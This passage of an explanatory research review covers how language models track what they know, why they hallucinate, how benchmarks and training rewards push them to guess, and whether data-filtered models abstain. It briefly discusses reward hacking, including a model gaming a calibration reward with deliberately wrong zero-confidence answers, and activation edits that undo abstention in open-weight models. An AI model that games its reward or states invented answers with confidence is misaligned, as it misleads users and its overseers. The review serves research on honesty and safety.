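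The researchers found these features in the version of Gemma that had only been pretrained, so pretraining had already produced the signal. Fine-tuning seems to have connected that signal to refusals.

The signal also affects recall. Certain attention heads normally carry facts from a name to the position where the model generates its answer. These heads attended less to unknown names, and strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to known ones. So if the signal wrongly marks a name as unknown, the model could fail to use a fact it has stored.

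When asked directly whether it was sure it knew a player or a film, the smaller Gemma model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Changing the features shifted this answer only slightly. This is another case where a model's answers are less informative than its internal signals.

These features concern whole people and things, but Ferrando and colleagues also looked for signs that a particular answer would be wrong. In a small Gemma chat model, the activity of one feature before the answer began separated correct from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to phrases about missing information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. This level of accuracy is useful, but it would still let many confident errors through.

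### How a familiar name leads to a wrong answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, seems to decline questions by default. A group of "can't answer" features becomes active whenever a user asks it something. If the question contains a name the model recognises, other features suppress this group and the model answers. For example, it answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognise, it replies with an apology that it can't find a record of him.

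Interventions support this account. Strengthening the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin makes the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening them during the question about Jordan sometimes produces words that suggest doubt. But the account is probably incomplete, because strengthening the features for unknown names isn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the other interventions have to be large to have much effect.

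It does explain one kind of error well. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he didn't write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, although the model evidently couldn't recall any of his papers. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline the Karpathy question too.

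Filtering could create the same situation. A filter that removes documents about how to make a virus more dangerous will leave many news reports and history books that mention the virus. The model would then recognise the name and might invent a method instead of declining. Rathi and Radford's filtered model answered without the necessary knowledge when it blamed botulism on bullying. Invented instructions may be useless to an attacker, but an invented answer could mislead a doctor with a legitimate question. Removing every mention of the virus might make the model more likely to decline, but it would also remove much more harmless knowledge. None of the experiments on names tested filtered models, so this remains a prediction.

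### Confident errors appear along with knowledge

A person's fame only roughly indicates how often a model has seen them, so invented people make a better test. Zucchet and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model on biographies of invented people, then compared those people with others the model had never seen. During the plateau before recall begins, the model based its guesses on how common each answer was, which is the best possible way to guess about a person it has never seen.

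Once the model began to learn facts about individuals, it also began making confident wrong predictions about people it had not seen. Suppose there are 200 equally common birthplaces. A model that knows nothing about a person should give each city a probability of 0.5%, for a loss of 5.3. If it gives 90% to one wrong city and divides the rest evenly, the right city gets about 0.05% and the loss rises to 7.6, which is worse than before the model had learned about anyone.

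One likely reason is that every name in the training data came with a full set of facts, so the model had no examples in which the right response to a name was to express doubt. The same mechanism that retrieves a birthplace for a known name may produce one for any name.

The model was less confident about people it had never seen in training than about people it had, so its confidence contained some information about exposure. But the experiment didn't test whether confidence differs between people seen three times and people seen 300 times. Chang and colleagues controlled the number of exposures, but they measured the probability of the right answer, not the model's confidence in whatever answer it would give. Gottesman and colleagues counted exposures to real facts but recorded only whether the answers were right. The link between the number of exposures and confidence is therefore mostly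 inferred from how well known people and facts are.

A direct test would vary how often a model sees a person mentioned separately from how often it sees a particular fact about them. Researchers could invent people, mention some a thousand times and others ten times, and state each person's birthplace in none, three or a hundred documents. They could then compare the model's token probabilities, internal features and stated confidence. If familiarity drives the sense of knowing, the model should be most overconfident about the birthplaces of people it has seen mentioned a thousand times but whose birthplace it has never seen.

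### Knowledge that a model doesn't express

A model can also store facts that don't show up in its answers, which *Inside-Out* (2025) calls hidden factual knowledge. Its practical importance is clearest after unlearning, because Łucki and colleagues' RMU model still stored the biology that unlearning seemed to have removed. Large models also seem to store many obscure facts that they have trouble recalling.

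Internal signals may reveal some of this knowledge before the model writes anything. Ferrando and colleagues cite work by Gottesman and Geva, who trained simple classifiers on a model's activations for a name. The classifiers' scores correlated with how accurately the model could answer questions about that name. But this test has the same weakness as the features for known names, because it measures a model's overall knowledge of a subject. A model could score highly for a virus because it has learned the virus's history and symptoms, whether or not it has learned the hazardous method.

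A developer therefore can't take "I don't know" as proof that a removal has worked. The model may never have learned the fact, unlearning may be blocking the answer, or the model may have failed to recognise the name. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to try other wordings, sample many answers and retrain the model on related facts.

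## Can a model be trained to recognise what it does not know?

Training can make a model much better at declining questions it would get wrong, though the model usually gives fewer right answers as a result. Pretraining alone doesn't teach this ability, because it trains the model to imitate text that mostly gives answers. Later training can improve or weaken the ability, depending on what it rewards.

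### Facts that appear only once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a lower limit on how often a base model (a model straight out of pretraining) produces hallucinations, or plausible falsehoods. The limit concerns arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. It depends on the singleton rate, the share of training statements that give a fact found nowhere else in the data. With a probability of at least 99%,

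error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is the number of wrong answers to each question, N is the number of training statements and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

Suppose the training data contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears only once, so the singleton rate is 20%. There are 364 wrong dates for each person, so the second term subtracts about 0.5 percentage points, and the third subtracts about 1.5. If δ is close to zero, at least 18% of the birthdays the model produces will be wrong. With only one million statements and the same singleton rate, the third term would be nearly 12 points and this lower bound would fall below 8%.

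Singletons matter because the share of items that appear once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new, a result that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the statements are singletons, about a fifth of new questions will concern people whose birthdays did not appear in the training data. Even a model that remembered every singleton would have to guess those birthdays. It could be perfectly calibrated, giving each date a probability of 1/365, and any date it produced would still almost certainly be wrong. Real models also forget much of what appears only once in training, as Chang and colleagues' measurements suggest, so their error rate should be higher than the limit.

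The calibration term δ is less demanding than the usual definition of calibration. It compares how often the model's outputs and real text exceed a single probability threshold. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small. If the model gave too much probability to everything above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down would reduce its loss, and training tends to make such easy improvements.

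The theorem assumes that every question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the others, and that the training data contains no errors. Errors in real data would probably make things worse. The theorem also assumes that people ask about each fact as often as the training text states it, which is no longer true after filtering.

The limit doesn't apply to a model that says "I don't know" more often than such replies appear in its training text. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never makes a mistake, but it imitates its training text poorly, so its δ is large. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain summary of the paper, therefore describes hallucinations as avoidable.

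An earlier version of the theorem, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), left out both questions and abstention. *Innovation* (2026) separates two claims in that paper: that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate, and that it does so at roughly the rate that unseen facts come up. Without an extra assumption about how probability is spread over the unseen facts, the bound becomes vacuous once the training set is large enough. The 20% in the birthday example is therefore a result about an idealised kind of fact, not a forecast for a real subject.

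### Why tests reward guessing

Developers could train a base model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right would average 0.3 points by guessing and zero by abstaining, so it scores higher if it always guesses.

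A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a model is right with probability p and loses k points when it is wrong, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × k

Abstaining scores zero. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the test should set k = t/(1 − t). The table gives the expected score for answering. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

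| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (threshold 50%) | Penalty 3 (threshold 75%) | Penalty 9 (threshold 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its scoring guide might still rank "I don't know" below a passable answer containing a hallucination. The researchers think that adding more specialised hallucination tests won't help much while the main tests still reward guessing. They want the main tests to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalties in the instructions, so that a model can adjust how often it abstains. *Evaluating large language models for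 accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, keeps this proposal and now calls such tests "open rubric" evaluations.

### How strong is the incentive?

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how much of the problem the incentive causes. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that tests don't directly cause hallucinations. Tests contribute to them only if developers train or select models to score well on those tests.

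The incentive to guess also depends on the type of question. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that guessing is always worthwhile on multiple-choice tests, even for a model that knows nothing, but is worthwhile on open questions only if the model has some information. A random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, so binary grading gives a model hardly any incentive to guess at obscure facts, but no incentive to abstain either.

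*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) raises a different objection, that Kalai and colleagues mention two possible causes of false answers without separating them experimentally. A model may be unable to recall the fact, or training may have rewarded it for answering anyway. The paper proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model knows similarly little about both, but the honest response differs.

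Training experiments provide the most direct support for the incentive argument. *KARL* (2026) used reinforcement learning on short factual questions, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Accuracy rose, but the models stopped abstaining altogether. Giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer can cause the opposite problem. A model that is often wrong early in training may learn to abstain on nearly everything, and then it no longer produces the right answers that would earn a reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) had more success with a moderate reward for "I don't know", which substantially reduced wrong answers without badly harming performance, particularly in larger models.

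### Fine-tuning on facts a model doesn't know

Fine-tuning can teach a model to guess even without rewards, if the training examples contain facts that are new to it. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a base version of Google's PaLM 2. To find out which facts the model already knew, the researchers first asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, each time taking its most likely answer and 16 random samples. They counted a fact as unknown if none of these 170 answers was right. About 36% of the facts were unknown by this test.

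The researchers then fine-tuned the model on questions and answers with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones much more slowly. If training stopped when performance on a separate set of questions peaked, the unknown examples did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. As it learned more of them, it began to get other questions wrong. Accuracy closely followed

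accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

where K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model had learned, each as a share of the whole training set. With equal numbers of both, learning all the unknown examples should cost 8.3 × 0.5 ≈ 4.2 percentage points. In the actual experiment, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% at the end.

The model also got worse at recalling facts it had known well. A version trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of the best-known test questions correctly at the early stopping point, but only 55.8% by the end of training. Accuracy also fell on types of question that were not in the training set. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies. Gekhman and colleagues infer that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers that its knowledge didn't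 support. However, forgetting could also explain some of the loss, and they tested only one model.

The model did better overall after fine-tuning on facts it had recalled in some attempts but not others than after fine-tuning only on the facts it knew best, apparently because the less familiar facts helped it use knowledge it recalled less reliably.

The same experiment suggests a remedy. In the half-unknown training set, the researchers replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". The table converts their results into shares of all test questions.

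| Answer given for unknown examples | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | Stopped early | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| The correct answer | Continued to the end | 39% | 61% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36% | 22% | 41% |
| "I don't know" | Continued to the end | 34% | 21% | 44% |

Wrong answers fell by more than half, but right answers fell by about seven percentage points. A test that doesn't penalise wrong answers would therefore rank the more honest model lower, as Kalai and colleagues complain.

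Gekhman and colleagues also cite Kang and colleagues (2024), who found that a fine-tuned model responds to unfamiliar questions the way its training examples responded to unfamiliar questions. That would explain both results. Training on correct answers to questions the model can't answer would teach it to guess, while training on "I don't know" would teach it to give that response instead.

### Rewarding honest confidence

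A model that only chooses between answering and abstaining hides how unsure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead trained a model to give an answer together with a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

The second part is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. If the model has a 30% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.09 when it reports 30% confidence and −0.27 when it reports 90%. For an answer with a chance p of being right, reporting p maximises the expected reward, which is then p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best to give the answer it thinks most likely.

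Not every reward for calibration has this property. A model can be perfectly calibrated by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting zero confidence. Under Damani and colleagues' formula, this scores zero, which is less than any honest attempt scores on average. With a logarithmic penalty instead, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would average about −0.31, so the deliberate error would score higher. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows the danger in practice, with accuracy dropping from 9.3% to zero when the reward covered only calibration.

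Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that came with eight paragraphs of text. For two thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so there was good reason for low confidence. They measured the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | Confidence gap | Accuracy, six other tests | Confidence gap, other tests |
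|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy and nearly closed the confidence gap on familiar questions. On tests outside the training task, the ordinary reward widened the gap, while the calibration reward halved it to 0.21, which means that confidence was still wrong by an average of 21 percentage points. Much of the uncertainty in training also came from paragraphs missing from the prompt, which may be easier for a model to detect than facts missing from its own parameters.

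### Do models act on their confidence?

A confidence signal is useful for abstention only if it affects whether the model answers. The features for known and unknown names described earlier do affect this. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, looked for a more general signal, using 1,000 SimpleQA questions converted to multiple choice.

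They first asked four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, to choose one of four answers, and calculated confidence from the probability of the chosen option. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option that let the model abstain. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second, and its effect was about ten times as large as those of the alternative explanations they tested, such as question wording. The models' stated confidence also helped predict abstention, but it was worse than the calculated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

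To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers changed Gemma's activations as it ran. Using only correctly answered questions, they compared its average activations on 25 it had answered with high confidence and 25 it had answered with low confidence. Shifting the activations towards the high-confidence average made Gemma abstain less, and shifting them in the opposite direction made it abstain more.

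This is good evidence that something like confidence controls abstention, but the direction they used may not represent confidence alone. They chose the two groups by how much more probability Gemma gave to its best answer than to abstaining, so the direction could partly represent a tendency to abstain, whatever causes it. The models also chose from a list, and the prompt wrongly suggested that some questions might have no correct option. The models may behave differently on open questions without that warning.

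### How current models do

Recent models know more than those of a year ago, but the best ones still usually answer when they don't know. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a test that penalises wrong answers. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining neither raises nor lowers the score. It also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model didn't answer correctly.

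In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra first with a score of 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 43. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%. Its accuracy and score imply that it got about 24% of the questions wrong and declined about 9%, so when it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one nearly three times out of four. In April, Artificial Analysis had given GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a score of 20, which implies 37% wrong and 6% declined. Most of Claude Fable 5.1's 23-point lead over GPT-5.5 comes from knowing more, since it would still have scored about 39 if it had declined as rarely as GPT-5.5 when it lacked the answer.

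Developers have to look at accuracy as well as the hallucination rate, because the rate alone can be misleading. In September, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but such a tiny model can achieve that only by declining to answer almost everything it doesn't know. At the launch in 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, 28%, while Grok 4 had the highest accuracy.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Most scores fell as a result, and they aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

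### Does a filtered model know what it is missing?

A filtered model doesn't automatically decline questions about the subject it never learned. Rathi and Radford asked their chat-trained models everyday health questions, and the token-filtered ones often gave false answers. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and another listed cancer and heart disease as possible causes of dry lips. Many answers were obvious nonsense, but answers like the one about dry lips are more dangerous because a worried reader could believe them. A larger filtered model would probably write more convincing falsehoods.

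A developer wouldn't see this from the singleton rate. If 2% of users' questions concern a subject that the filter removed, the model will get nearly all of them wrong unless it abstains. But the filter also removed the subject's singletons, so the rate calculated from the remaining data can make the model look more reliable than it is.

Rathi and Radford then tested whether training could fix the problem. They fine-tuned the models to refuse health questions and answer general requests as usual, then evaluated them on new examples of both. The model trained with medical words removed refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more general requests. The model trained with loss masking, which had read medical words without learning to predict them, refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered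 model did worst, refusing general requests almost as often as health questions.

This was surprising, because earlier work on toxic text had found that models trained on less of it became worse at recognising it. Rathi and Radford attribute the difference to medicine having its own vocabulary. A model trained without medical words only has to separate words it has learned from words it hasn't. Toxic text mostly consists of ordinary words in a harmful combination, so the model can't recognise it the same way. Document filtering may have failed because it leaves scattered medical words in other documents, which blurs the difference between learned and unlearned words, although the experiment didn't test this.

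Simple classifiers could separate medical from other words using a filtered model's activations about as well as they could with an unfiltered model's, especially at larger sizes. But with the filtered model, they had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A filtered model may therefore recognise that a question is medical without recognising what kind of medicine it is about. That would make the shortcut hard to use for a developer who wanted the model to refuse questions about viruses but discuss headaches.

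Refusing a whole subject also isn't quite the same as recognising ignorance. The refusal examples covered health questions in general, including any the model could have answered from its remaining training data. A better test would mix questions about filtered facts with questions about related facts the model had learned, and check whether it declined only the first kind.

Ordinary fine-tuning could make the problem worse. The examples that turn a base model into an assistant often include some medical questions with correct answers. Nearly all of these facts would be new to a filtered model, and Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest that training on them for long enough would teach it to guess. A developer could remove these examples or replace the answers with "I don't know". Developers already know what the filter removed, so they wouldn't need 170 attempts per question to find the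 unknown facts. They would only have to check for facts that the model had learned from documents the filter missed.

### Why abstention doesn't stop misuse

When a filtered model answers "I don't know", it mainly protects people who ask in good faith, such as a doctor who might otherwise use an invented dose. It does less to stop an attacker, because the model would otherwise have given them a false answer.

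Even if false answers waste an attacker's time, the same model would give them to everyone, and an attacker can check an answer against other sources or test it. Some guesses may also be right. A model trained to decline won't offer those guesses by default, but this is weak protection because a user can ask it to guess anyway.

When a model still has the knowledge, as it does after refusal training or most unlearning, abstaining keeps it from giving a user a dangerous answer, but this behaviour is easy to change. The changes to Gemma's activations that altered how often it abstained were at most 6% as large as its normal activations, and anyone with the weights of an open model can make changes of that kind. An "I don't know" also doesn't prove that knowledge has been removed, so developers should measure what a filtered model knows before they teach it to decline.
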